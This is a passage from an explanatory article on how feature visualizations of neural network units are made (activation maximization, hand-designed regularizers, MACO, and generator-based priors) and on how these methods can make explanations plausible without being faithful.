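# Natural-looking explanations of neural network features, and what they can hide

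## What it means to explain a unit, and when an explanation is faithful

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps are its weights, which a training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The finished network may work well even though nobody knows what its parts compute. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and one common approach is to explain a small part of the network with a picture or a short text that shows what the part responds to.

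The most direct ways of making pictures to explain a unit often produce unrecognizable images. Researchers therefore steer the pictures towards natural photographs, and text explanations towards fluent English. This makes the explanations easier to read and believe, but it may also add content that doesn't come from the unit.

### Units, activations and features

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It processes an image in layers, each working on the numbers that the previous layer produced. The article *Zoom In* describes how the network detects a dog head from its eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car from its wheels and windows.

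Each layer consists of neurons, each of which combines numbers from the previous layer into one number, its activation. In an image network, the same neuron recurs at every position in the picture, and the copies together form a channel. The last layer gives one number for each class, such as "bell pepper". Neurons, channels and class outputs are all units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as anything in the network that yields a single number for each input, including a weighted combination of neurons. Such a combination is a direction in activation space. If a layer's activations are the coordinates of a point, the combination measures how far the point lies along that direction.

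A feature is a property of the input that a unit's activation tracks, whether or not people have a word for it. For example, unit 143 in the layer "mixed4a" of InceptionV1 responds to something close to the texture of dog fur, and that texture is its feature. Usage varies. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) reserves "feature" for characteristics that a network uses to form its output, while Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply it to any subspace of the network's internal representation, meaningful or not.

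Single neurons are not always good units to explain. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. One remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction then becomes a unit to explain. These directions are often easier to interpret, but as Joshi and colleagues point out, training only finds a set of directions that reconstructs the activations well and does not establish that it is the only such set.

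### Searching for images and synthesizing them

The older way to explain a unit is to run the network on many images and look at those that excite the unit most. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the collection of images, the search is for

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} a(x).$$

Real photographs are varied and can show what excites a unit weakly as well as strongly, but they can be ambiguous. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph alone doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. The usual nine top images may also show only one of several kinds of thing that excite the unit. Matching units to labelled concepts has a similar problem. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*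 mentions a unit whose activation correlates best with "cat", but which appears to respond to whiskers pointing left.

The alternative is to make the image. Activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2009, drops the restriction to a collection and searches all possible images:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} a(x).$$

Nobody can try every image, so the search usually proceeds by gradient ascent. It starts from random noise. For every pixel, the computer works out whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the unit's activation, and by how much. It then nudges all the pixels accordingly and repeats the calculation on the new image:

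$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the nudge. Training a network relies on the same calculus, but there the weights change; here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. The search climbs to a nearby peak, not necessarily the highest one. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the same formula and the same procedure.

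Synthesis can separate what causes an activation from what only tends to accompany the cause. If a unit responds to birds but not to the branches they perch on, the gradient does not push the synthesized image towards including a branch. But a single synthesized image can also mislead. For unit 143, Olah and colleagues first obtained an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When they generated several images that were made to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture became the better guess. Real photographs broadly supported this guess, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

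### Why an unconstrained search gives noise

The pictures of unit 143 came from a search with extra constraints. Without those constraints, the search usually produces an image that people can't interpret. Nguyen and colleagues ran the unconstrained search on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, another ImageNet classifier. The final image activated the unit strongly and the network classified it as a bell pepper, but to a person it looked like coloured static.

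The formula maximises only the activation. A CaffeNet input has 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, more than 150,000 numbers, and very few settings of those numbers resemble a photograph. The network was trained only on photographs, so the search can produce images unlike any that training shaped its responses to. The architecture also contributes to the noise. Olah and colleagues trace part of it to operations that shrink the image between layers and leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, though they say the effect is not fully understood.

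These images are close relatives of adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly, in a way chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. For an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces the wrong label while leaving a valid image:

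$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where $m$ is the number of pixel values. They could only approximate the minimum, but the approximation was enough. In one set of 64 images the average distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and the altered pictures they display, which look unchanged, all came out as "ostrich".

Both procedures follow gradients to an image that produces a response no ordinary photograph of similar appearance would. An adversarial example starts from a real image and has to stay near it, while activation maximization can start elsewhere and end anywhere. Szegedy and colleagues found that a relatively large fraction of their adversarial examples also fooled networks with different designs or different training images. Later work links some of this transfer to non-robust features, which are patterns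 that predict the correct label but that an unnoticeable change can reverse.

To get readable pictures, researchers add regularizers that suppress noise, or draw the image with a generator trained on photographs. Trained generators give the most photorealistic results, but Olah and colleagues concede that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the generator.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

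*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its result. Researchers had often confused the two.

Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator added to a classifier and trained on human-written explanations. It learns to produce the sort of reason a person would give, but nothing ensures that the reason reflects what the classifier computed. They also consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation.

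The noise image for "bell pepper", by contrast, accurately records one input that strongly excites the unit, but nobody looking at it would learn what the unit is for.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users perform better without being faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though none of the highlights showed how it reasoned. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats usefulness as a separate quality from faithfulness and plausibility.

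Jacovi and Goldberg also call for grading faithfulness by degree instead of labeling explanations faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is simpler than the thing it explains, so it loses information, and there will always be some input on which it fails. Users need to know for which models and inputs it is faithful enough.

### Heat maps that survived random weights

A well-known experiment on saliency maps shows how much appearances can mislead. A saliency map explains a single decision by colouring the pixels that supposedly mattered most to it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, with random ones. They started at the output and worked back through 17 blocks until no trained weights remained, redrawing the maps at each stage. If a map explains what the network has learned,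 it should change as the trained weights are replaced.

Maps made directly from the gradient changed when the weights were randomized, as did those from GradCAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, stayed practically the same even when every weight was random. With two other methods, the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible, but the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for the label from evidence against it, were scrambled almost at once. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures much like some of the maps. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of the label "bird" whatever the network is doing.

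Later work limits what the test can prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that pure noise scores very well because one random map never resembles another. They add that randomizing only the upper layers leaves much of the computation in place, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When they blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction, Guided Backpropagation did better than the plain gradient. The test is therefore a poor way to rank methods, but it still gives reason to doubt any map that looks the same on a given image after all the weights are randomized.

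### What an explanation can be faithful to

For a unit, "what the network computes" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

An explanation may describe how the unit responds to ordinary inputs, like those the network receives in use. Oikarinen and colleagues take this approach when they define the goal as a readable approximation of the function from input to activation, and test it on a chosen dataset. The dataset has to include inputs that don't activate the unit. If a unit responds to dogs and cats but not to bears or flamingos, the label "animal" fits all its top images but is still wrong.

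An explanation may instead aim to describe a unit's response to any input, which is far more demanding. "Responds to bell peppers" may work well for photographs but fail completely on the static that excites the same unit. Szegedy and colleagues argued more generally that the images that excite a unit most give insight into one part of the input space and do not explain the unit's behaviour on the rest.

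An explanation may also describe the unit's causal role, meaning what its activation does to the output. A network can register a property without using it, since a later layer may discard the distinction, so testing a causal explanation requires an intervention. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed units from the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier by setting their output to zero. Removing four units out of 512, the ones that responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the 20 units most important for this task cut it to 53.5% but barely changed accuracy across all 365 scene types.

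That is good evidence that those units matter for ski resorts. But Bau and colleagues chose them by how much damage removing them did, and a unit can respond clearly to something without being important. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that, in two sets of image classifiers, removing channels that responded selectively to one class did no more harm than removing unselective ones. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the damage may be confined to a few classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes earlier work in which removing class-selective units hurt performance on particular classes, while gains on other classes hid the loss. The affected class was not always the one the unit responded to.

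In a language model, which produces text by predicting the next word or word fragment, what activates a unit can differ from what the unit does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) presents a unit that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but, when active, pushes the model's output towards the concept of war. A description based only on those sentences would be accurate about the inputs but would miss the effect. Both facts are needed to understand the unit, which promotes "war" in settings such as trade wars and bidding wars. Across several models, descriptions based on activating inputs were better at predicting what activates a unit, and descriptions based on outputs were better at identifying its effects, often by wide margins.

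In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, play the causal roles implied by their machine-written labels. For a neuron labelled "years", they could give the model the words "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with its value from a sentence about a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the model's answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played these roles, even though they chose neurons whose labels were among the best rated.

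A more recent proposal defines faithfulness by its use to an observer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, hold that a faithful explanation should help someone predict how a model will behave on related inputs. Their work concerns language models that explain their own answers, not single units. A second model guesses what the first will answer to a slightly altered question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

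$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

Across 18 models, the score, which Mayne and colleagues call normalized simulatability gain, ranged from 11% to 37%. About 5 to 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor guessed wrong. The problem in the punctuation example above doesn't arise here, because the observer has to predict the model's answer, not the correct one. The score depends heavily on which inputs count as related. The study's related inputs came from real datasets, with at most two attributes changed, so a high score is evidence about ordinary inputs. An explanation could score high and still be wrong about unusual inputs, or about which parts of the network produced the answer.

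## How hand-designed regularizers make visualizations readable

Researchers can get readable pictures from activation maximization by penalizing static-like noise, changing the path the search takes, or excluding some images entirely. They write these rules by hand, whereas a generative prior comes from a network that has learned what photographs look like.

The most common approach subtracts a penalty from the activation:

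$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big( s(x) - \lambda R(x) \big).$$

Here $s(x)$ is the unit's activation on the image $x$, written $a(x)$ in the previous section. The regularizer $R(x)$ is large for the kinds of image the researcher wants to avoid, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the search puts on keeping $R(x)$ low relative to increasing the activation. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula reduces to plain activation maximization.

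### Penalizing fine detail

An image can be written as a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and directions. Broad stripes, or low frequencies, make up smooth shapes and gradual shading, while narrow stripes, or high frequencies, make up edges, fine textures and static. Images optimized without a regularizer have far too much energy in the high frequencies, so one family of regularizers penalizes those frequencies.

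Total variation does this by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, use a version that, for a grey image and apart from a scaling constant, is

$$R(x) = \sum_{v,u} \Big( (x_{v,u+1} - x_{v,u})^2 + (x_{v+1,u} - x_{v,u})^2 \Big)^{\beta/2},$$

where $v$ and $u$ number the rows and columns. A flat patch adds nothing to the sum. Static adds a great deal, because almost every pixel differs from its neighbours. The standard choice, $\beta = 1$, left isolated spikes in the images. Setting $\beta = 2$ punishes large jumps more heavily, which removes the spikes but blurs the picture.

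Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how such penalties affect readability and accuracy in a related task, reconstructing a photograph from a layer's activations. They asked 13 people which of two reconstructions from AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, had the more easily understood content. For every layer tested, people preferred at least a little regularization to none, and for the deepest layers they strongly preferred a lot. But strong regularization made reconstructions from the early layers much less accurate, while hardly affecting those from deep layers. Early layers keep nearly all the detail of a photograph, so a penalty on detail removes more information from their reconstructions.

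Blurring the image during the search has a similar effect. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, alternate between a step that raises the activation and a step that tidies the image:

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta \frac{\partial s}{\partial x}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $r$ returns a slightly more regular version of its input. They tried four kinds of tidying. One shrinks every pixel value a little, so that a few extreme pixels cannot dominate. Another applies a blur. The other two set pixels to zero if their values are small or if they contribute little to the activation. Without such clipping, every pixel in the background drifts towards some pattern that raises the activation slightly.

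The four rules worked better together than alone, but someone has to choose the strength of each. Yosinski and colleagues looked at the results of 300 random combinations of these settings and kept four. For the "gorilla" output, one combination brings out broad shapes, another fine detail, and another a sparse set of important regions. The unit is the same each time, so the differences come from the settings. They recommend looking at the results of all four combinations together.

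*Feature Visualization* points out that frequency penalties suppress real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, helps only slightly.

### Where the high frequencies come from

Part of the noise comes from how image networks shrink their input. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces it to convolution, in which a small window slides across the image and computes one number at each stop. The distance between stops is the stride. If a window three pixels wide moves along a single row of pixels with a stride of two, it covers pixels 0, 1 and 2, then 2, 3 and 4, then 4, 5 and 6. Away from the ends of the row, every even-numbered pixel falls in two windows and every odd-numbered pixel in only one.

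To compute the gradient, the computer works backwards through the network and adds up each pixel's contributions from all the windows that contain it. Even-numbered pixels therefore receive twice as many contributions as odd-numbered ones. In two dimensions the imbalances multiply, so some pixels receive four times as many as others, in a checkerboard pattern. Gradient ascent then adds this pattern to the image.

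Max pooling, another way of shrinking the image, keeps only the largest value in each window, so the gradient passes back only to the position that held that value. Odena and colleagues believe this produces the less regular high-frequency noise that accompanies the checkerboards.

Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest a further cause. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge detectors tuned to the broadest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five tuned to the finest. To use both kinds of information, the next layer may need larger weights on the weaker, fine-detail signals, and these weights would also magnify fine detail when the gradient travels back.

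The checkerboard comes from a correct gradient, and the unit really is more sensitive to some pixels than to the pixels beside them. Odena and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this might make adversarial examples worse. Removing the pattern discards this information about the network, which matters little if the aim is to tell units apart, because the same grid affects every unit above the layer that causes it.

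### Moving the image during the search

Transformation robustness looks for an image that still excites the unit after small movements. If $\tau$ is a random shift, rotation or change of size, the search becomes

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[ s(\tau(x)) \big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ means the average over the possible movements. In practice, the computer draws one random movement at each step, applies it to the image and then computes the gradient.

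Much of the static depends on how it lines up with the pixel grid, so a shift of a pixel or two can spoil its effect but not that of a dog's face. Random shifts, known as jitter, also weaken the checkerboard, because the most sensitive pixels fall in different places at different steps and part of the pattern cancels out. Odena and colleagues show that the artifacts are severe when the network stays in one position and milder when it moves at every step. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter brought out larger and crisper structures in the image for AlexNet's "tree frog" output, so it avoids the usual loss of sharpness.

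The movements can be very small. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, changes its size by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. But these movements also make it harder to show any genuine response that depends on exact position, size or angle. If a unit responds only to a line at a precise angle, rotation will weaken that line in the picture.

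### Changing the route instead of the destination

Preconditioning leaves the score of every image alone and changes how the search moves between images. Suppose the computer stores the image as a set of numbers $z$, related to the pixels by $x = Mz$ for some fixed matrix $M$. Gradient ascent on $z$ then moves the pixels by

$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon \, M M^{\top} \frac{\partial s}{\partial x}.$$

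The preconditioner $MM^{\top}$ stretches the step in some directions and shrinks it in others. If $M$ is invertible, every image is still available and has the same activation as before, so the best image does not change. But a regularizer moves the best image to a point where any further gain in activation would increase the penalty by the same amount.

Olah and colleagues chose $M$ using the statistics of photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together. They therefore optimized in Fourier space, where the search adjusts the strengths of the wave patterns that make up an image instead of its pixels. They first scaled these patterns so that all frequencies have equal energy. They also measured the correlations between colours in the training photographs and replaced red, green and blue with combinations that vary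 independently. In these coordinates, a step of a given size changes broad shapes much more than fine detail. High frequencies can build up only if the gradient consistently pushes towards them.

A preconditioner changes the coordinates of the search, and when there are many peaks, the coordinates influence which one the search reaches. With only one peak, a long enough search should reach it with or without a preconditioner. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) gives an example with two numbers, each adjusted to minimize $(z^2-1)^2$, which is lowest at both $1$ and $-1$. If the two numbers start at random and move separately, they end up with opposite signs half the time. If each is partly made from a shared component, they agree more often, although the function they minimize is the same.

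Olah and colleagues could not tell how much their preconditioner improved the pictures by speeding up the search and how much by leading it to different peaks. Plain gradient ascent kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests that it was only slow. But with every regularizer switched off, the preconditioner still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. Their pictures come from 2,560 steps, so they don't show what the search would reach much later.

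### A spectrum from static to photographs

*Feature Visualization* arranges all these methods by how strongly they restrict the image. The unrestricted search is at one end. Frequency penalties come next, followed by transformation robustness and then priors learned from photographs. Dataset examples are at the other end, since they allow only real images.

Weak regularization avoids misleading correlations, but the images have less to do with how the network behaves in real use. Strong regularization makes the images realistic but can bring those correlations back. For example, the image for a unit that responds only to birds might also include a branch. Hand-designed methods fall between these extremes. Olah and colleagues got their best results by combining a preconditioner with transformation robustness.

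### MACO and the limits of slowing things down

That combination worked well on InceptionV1 but not on many later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. They made ten visualizations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaged the strengths of their wave patterns. The visualizations had much more high-frequency energy than real photographs, a problem that older networks such as VGG did not show. A preconditioner only slows the buildup of high frequencies, and in the transformer they eventually appeared in the images.

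Their solution, MACO, fixes the amount of each frequency in advance. Every wave pattern in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its stripes. MACO sets each magnitude $r$ to its average over a collection of natural images such as ImageNet, and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[ s\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big) \Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \, |\mathcal{F}(x)|.$$

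Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of photographs. Fel and colleagues chose to vary the phases because people recognize objects mainly by phase. Unlike a preconditioner, MACO makes most images unreachable, however long the search runs. It needs no penalty weight $\lambda$ and needs only two transformations, random cropping and added noise.

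MACO's images were closer to photographs of the right class than those from the older Fourier method on all three networks tested. Other classifiers also recognized them more often. Across the three networks and six other classifiers, accuracy was between 48% and 97% for MACO and between 20% and 64% for the older method. This is good evidence that the images contain patterns that many networks associate with the class, but weaker evidence about the network under study, because a pattern that only this network used would lower the score.

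Making the images more readable also lowered their activation. On FlexiViT, another vision transformer, the full MACO method reached a class output of 5.12. Without the cropping, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant regions, the output rose to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs. Fel and colleagues conclude that plausible images do not necessarily maximize the output. Full MACO still improved on both activation and plausibility compared with the older Fourier method, which reached an output of 3.22 with all its transformations and produced less plausible images.

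Fixing the magnitudes does not guarantee a readable picture. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, used MACO on 100 random features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, trained on the vision network DINOv3. Human raters scored the clarity of the pictures at 1.92 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. MACO controls how much fine detail the image contains overall, but the phases still determine where that detail goes and what it forms.

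### Visualizing features inside a diffusion model

Researchers still use the older regularizers on new kinds of network. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) used them to visualize features from a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. This diffusion model generates an image by gradually removing noise from a compressed version of it, called a latent, so the search changes the latent and a decoder turns the result into a picture.

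The method uses small random movements, a filter that weakens high frequencies in the gradient and, for some units, total variation and gradient smoothing. It also adds two new penalties. One discourages latent values outside the range from −3 to 3, which were rare in the decoder's training. The other keeps the mean and spread of the latent values close to those of a standard normal distribution.

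Even with these regularizers, a search that started from random noise produced noise for every unit tested in the layer under study. Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore started from an image that the diffusion model generated while they artificially strengthened the feature, a technique called steering. Searches on early layers gave clear pictures even without regularizers. That fits the explanation of the noise given above, since the gradient passes back through fewer layers.

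Starting from a generated image makes it harder to tell what the feature contributed. There is fairly good evidence that feature 9984 contributed the strokes that consistently run from top left to bottom right in its pictures. The dataset examples share this diagonal layout, although they have no object or texture in common. Images made by steering the feature do not show a consistent diagonal, so the starting image probably did not supply it. For feature 10331, two of the three noise-removal stages examined gave clear human figures, but the third gave plain pictures resembling the starting image. The activation at that stage reached only 1.8, compared with 6.7 at the best stage.

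Feature 14 shows how much regularizers can change what a unit appears to represent. With weak regularization, the picture was a muddy, crowd-like texture. Stronger random movements and the bell-curve penalty turned it into cables, which also appear in the dataset examples. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the regularizers helped the search escape a poor local peak. The dataset examples support this, but comparing how strongly the two pictures activate the feature would be a better test. If the cables activate it more, the regularizers improved the search, but if they activate it less, the regularizers made the picture easier to name while weakening the activation.

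Such a check is more important because of how they chose the settings. They adjusted one group of settings at a time and kept a change only when the pictures looked better, which selects for plausible pictures rather than faithful ones.

### Whether hand-designed methods depend only on the model

Fel and colleagues argue that frequency penalties and transformations, the tradition MACO builds on, give faithful visualizations because "they only depend on the model under study". They say that with a learned generator, nobody can separate the model's contribution from the generator's.

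Zhou and colleagues supply the main objection. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the image that maximizes $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ also maximizes

$$\exp\big(s(x) - \lambda R(x)\big) = \exp\big(s(x)\big) \cdot \exp\big(-\lambda R(x)\big).$$

If we read the left side as an unnormalized probability, it describes a distribution over images, and the optimized image is its mode, the most probable point. The factor $\exp(-\lambda R(x))$ does not depend on the network. It acts as a prior that gives high probability to images with a low penalty. Under the total variation prior alone, the most probable image is a blank one. The final picture therefore reflects both the unit's response and the regularizer's effect, and Zhou and colleagues give oversmoothing under total variation as an example.

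This is partly a matter of terminology, and Yosinski and colleagues had already described their own rules as simple, hand-coded models of the probability of an image. But it does undermine the claim that the result depends only on the model. Each method brings in something from outside the network:

| Method | What it takes from outside the network |
|---|---|
| Total variation and blurring | An assumption that neighbouring pixels are similar, and a strength that the researcher chooses |
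| Jitter, rotation and scaling | A list of changes that should not affect the unit much |
| Fourier search with decorrelated colours | Typical frequency strengths and colour correlations in photographs |
| MACO | The average magnitudes of a collection of photographs |
| Szokalski and Modrzejewski | A starting image from the diffusion model, and the expected range of latent values |

Transformation robustness comes closest to fitting the claim. The search maximizes the average of $s(\tau(x))$ over the movements $\tau$, which equals $s(x)$ minus the average activation that the movements destroy. That lost activation is the penalty, and it depends on the network's responses, so only the choice of movements comes from outside the network.

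Simple priors also have an advantage, which is that researchers know what they favour. A smoothness penalty, for example, contains no information about dogs or branches. Mahendran and Vedaldi used this to interpret large green regions in some of their reconstructions. Their penalty encouraged only smoothness and treated all colours alike, so they concluded that the green probably came from the network. Researchers can rarely make such a simple inference with a learned generator.

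A hand-written regularization term can still introduce recognizable objects indirectly. Olah and colleagues report that their diversity term, which rewards a set of images for differing from one another, sometimes made unrelated details such as eyes appear. A prior can also mislead by removing things from an image, even if it adds nothing.

A small example shows how. Suppose a unit responds to two patterns, a fine texture of strength $a$ and a smooth shape of strength $b$, and its activation is $s = 3a + b$. The unit is three times as sensitive to the texture as to the shape. The search maximizes

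$$3a + b - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w_1 a^2 + w_2 b^2\right),$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the penalties on texture and shape. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $a = 3/w_1$ and $b = 1/w_2$. If both penalties are 1, the result is $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, and the picture shows mostly texture. If a frequency penalty raises $w_1$ to 30, the result is $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$. The picture now shows mainly the shape, and anyone looking at it would probably call the unit a shape detector. The activation falls from 10 to 1.3, but the picture alone does not reveal that.

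Whether the second picture is wrong depends on what it is supposed to explain. In the probability reading, a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}w_1a^2$ corresponds to a bell curve with variance $1/w_1$. Suppose real photographs match this prior, so that texture strength has a variance of 1/30, shape strength has a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. The texture then contributes $9 \times 1/30 = 0.3$ to the variance of the unit's activation, and the shape contributes 1. Shape therefore accounts for most of the variation in the unit's response to ordinary photographs, and the picture is a reasonable guide to that response. It is a poor guide to the effect of deliberately added texture, as in an adversarial attack. It may also mislead about ordinary photographs if they contain more texture than the prior assumes.

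A regularizer is easier to defend when its strength is based on measurements of the relevant inputs. MACO has this advantage because it takes its Fourier magnitudes from real photographs rather than from a researcher's visual judgment. But those magnitudes are averaged over a whole collection, and a unit may respond to something unusual. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture, particularly of a spurious feature, may have to depart from the natural spectrum.

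A preconditioner can produce the same misleading picture without changing the optimum. With both penalties still at 1, the optimization starts from $a = b = 0$ and uses a step size of 0.1 for the shape but one thirtieth of that for the texture. After 30 steps, $a$ is about 0.29 and $b$ about 0.96, so the shape dominates. After 2,000 steps, $a$ is almost 3 and the texture dominates, as it does at the optimum.

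Even with a well-chosen prior, a mode can be very unlike a typical sample. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a bell curve in many dimensions. Its most probable point is the centre, but almost every sample lies far from it. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one sample in a million comes within half the typical distance of the centre. An optimized image may likewise show a pattern in a form so extreme that it would almost never appear in a photograph. For example, feature 9984 reached an activation of 10.6 in the diffusion model, while its highest values in normal operation were between 3 and 4.

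## How generative priors shape what is shown

Unlike a hand-written regularizer, a generator trained on photographs contains information about what a beak or a street looks like, and it can fill in details that the unit's activation does not determine. This makes the pictures far more convincing, but it also makes it harder to tell which parts raise the activation and which parts the generator would have produced anyway.

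### Searching a generator's codes

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. The set of possible codes is its latent space. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, moved the search there. They adjusted the code $y$ and let the generator $G$ draw the image:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \big( s(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\| \big).$$

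Both networks stay fixed and only the code changes. A small penalty ($\lambda = 0.005$) and a limit on each number in the code keep it within the range that real photographs produce.

Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained this generator to reconstruct a photograph from the 4,096 activations that the photograph produces in a late layer of CaffeNet. They trained it to match the pixels, to match the activations, and to fool a second network, the discriminator, which was learning to tell generated images from real ones. A generator and a discriminator trained against each other in this way form a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

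The change of coordinates has a larger effect than the preconditioners of the previous section. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how each pixel changes with each number in the code. Leaving the small penalty aside, a step of size $\epsilon$ in the code moves the pixels by approximately

$$\epsilon\, J J^{\top} \frac{\partial s}{\partial x}.$$

This has the same form as a preconditioned step, except that $J$ rules out most changes to the image, whereas an invertible preconditioner only slows some of them down. From any given image, the search can move in at most 4,096 independent directions, although a CaffeNet input has more than 150,000 pixel values. If the unit responds strongly to a pattern that the generator cannot draw, the gradient towards that pattern has no effect on the code, and a viewer cannot tell from the finished picture that the pattern is missing.

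The activation is real, because the network computes it on the finished picture. But it does not show which parts of the picture are responsible, or whether an image outside the generator's range would excite the unit more. The choice of settings does not settle these questions either, because Nguyen and colleagues kept the settings that gave the best-looking images and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its picture was.

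They tested how much of the realism came from the generator by training three new classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. They cut the altered photographs into quarters and rejoined them in random order for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. They then visualized units from all three classifiers with the same generator. The visualizations for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail, while those for ordinary classes often showed coherent objects in natural colours.

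A second experiment examined classes such as "school bus" and "tabby cat", whose generated pictures often lacked a complete, well-placed object. Only 2% of the school bus photographs and 3% of the tabby photographs showed the standard view, compared with 49% for the brambling, a bird whose generated pictures came out well. Nguyen and colleagues moved the standard views from five such classes into new classes and trained another network. The pictures generated for the new classes' units showed whole buses and cats.

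These results are good evidence that layout, colour and sharpness can come from the network under study. But people can see all of these alterations, and neither experiment planted a pattern that the generator could not draw. The generator also drew faces badly, and its pictures got worse for networks less like CaffeNet. A poor picture may therefore be weak evidence about the unit, because it can result from a mismatch between CaffeNet and the network under study, or from a gradient weakened by a deeper network.

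### Two generators on the same neuron

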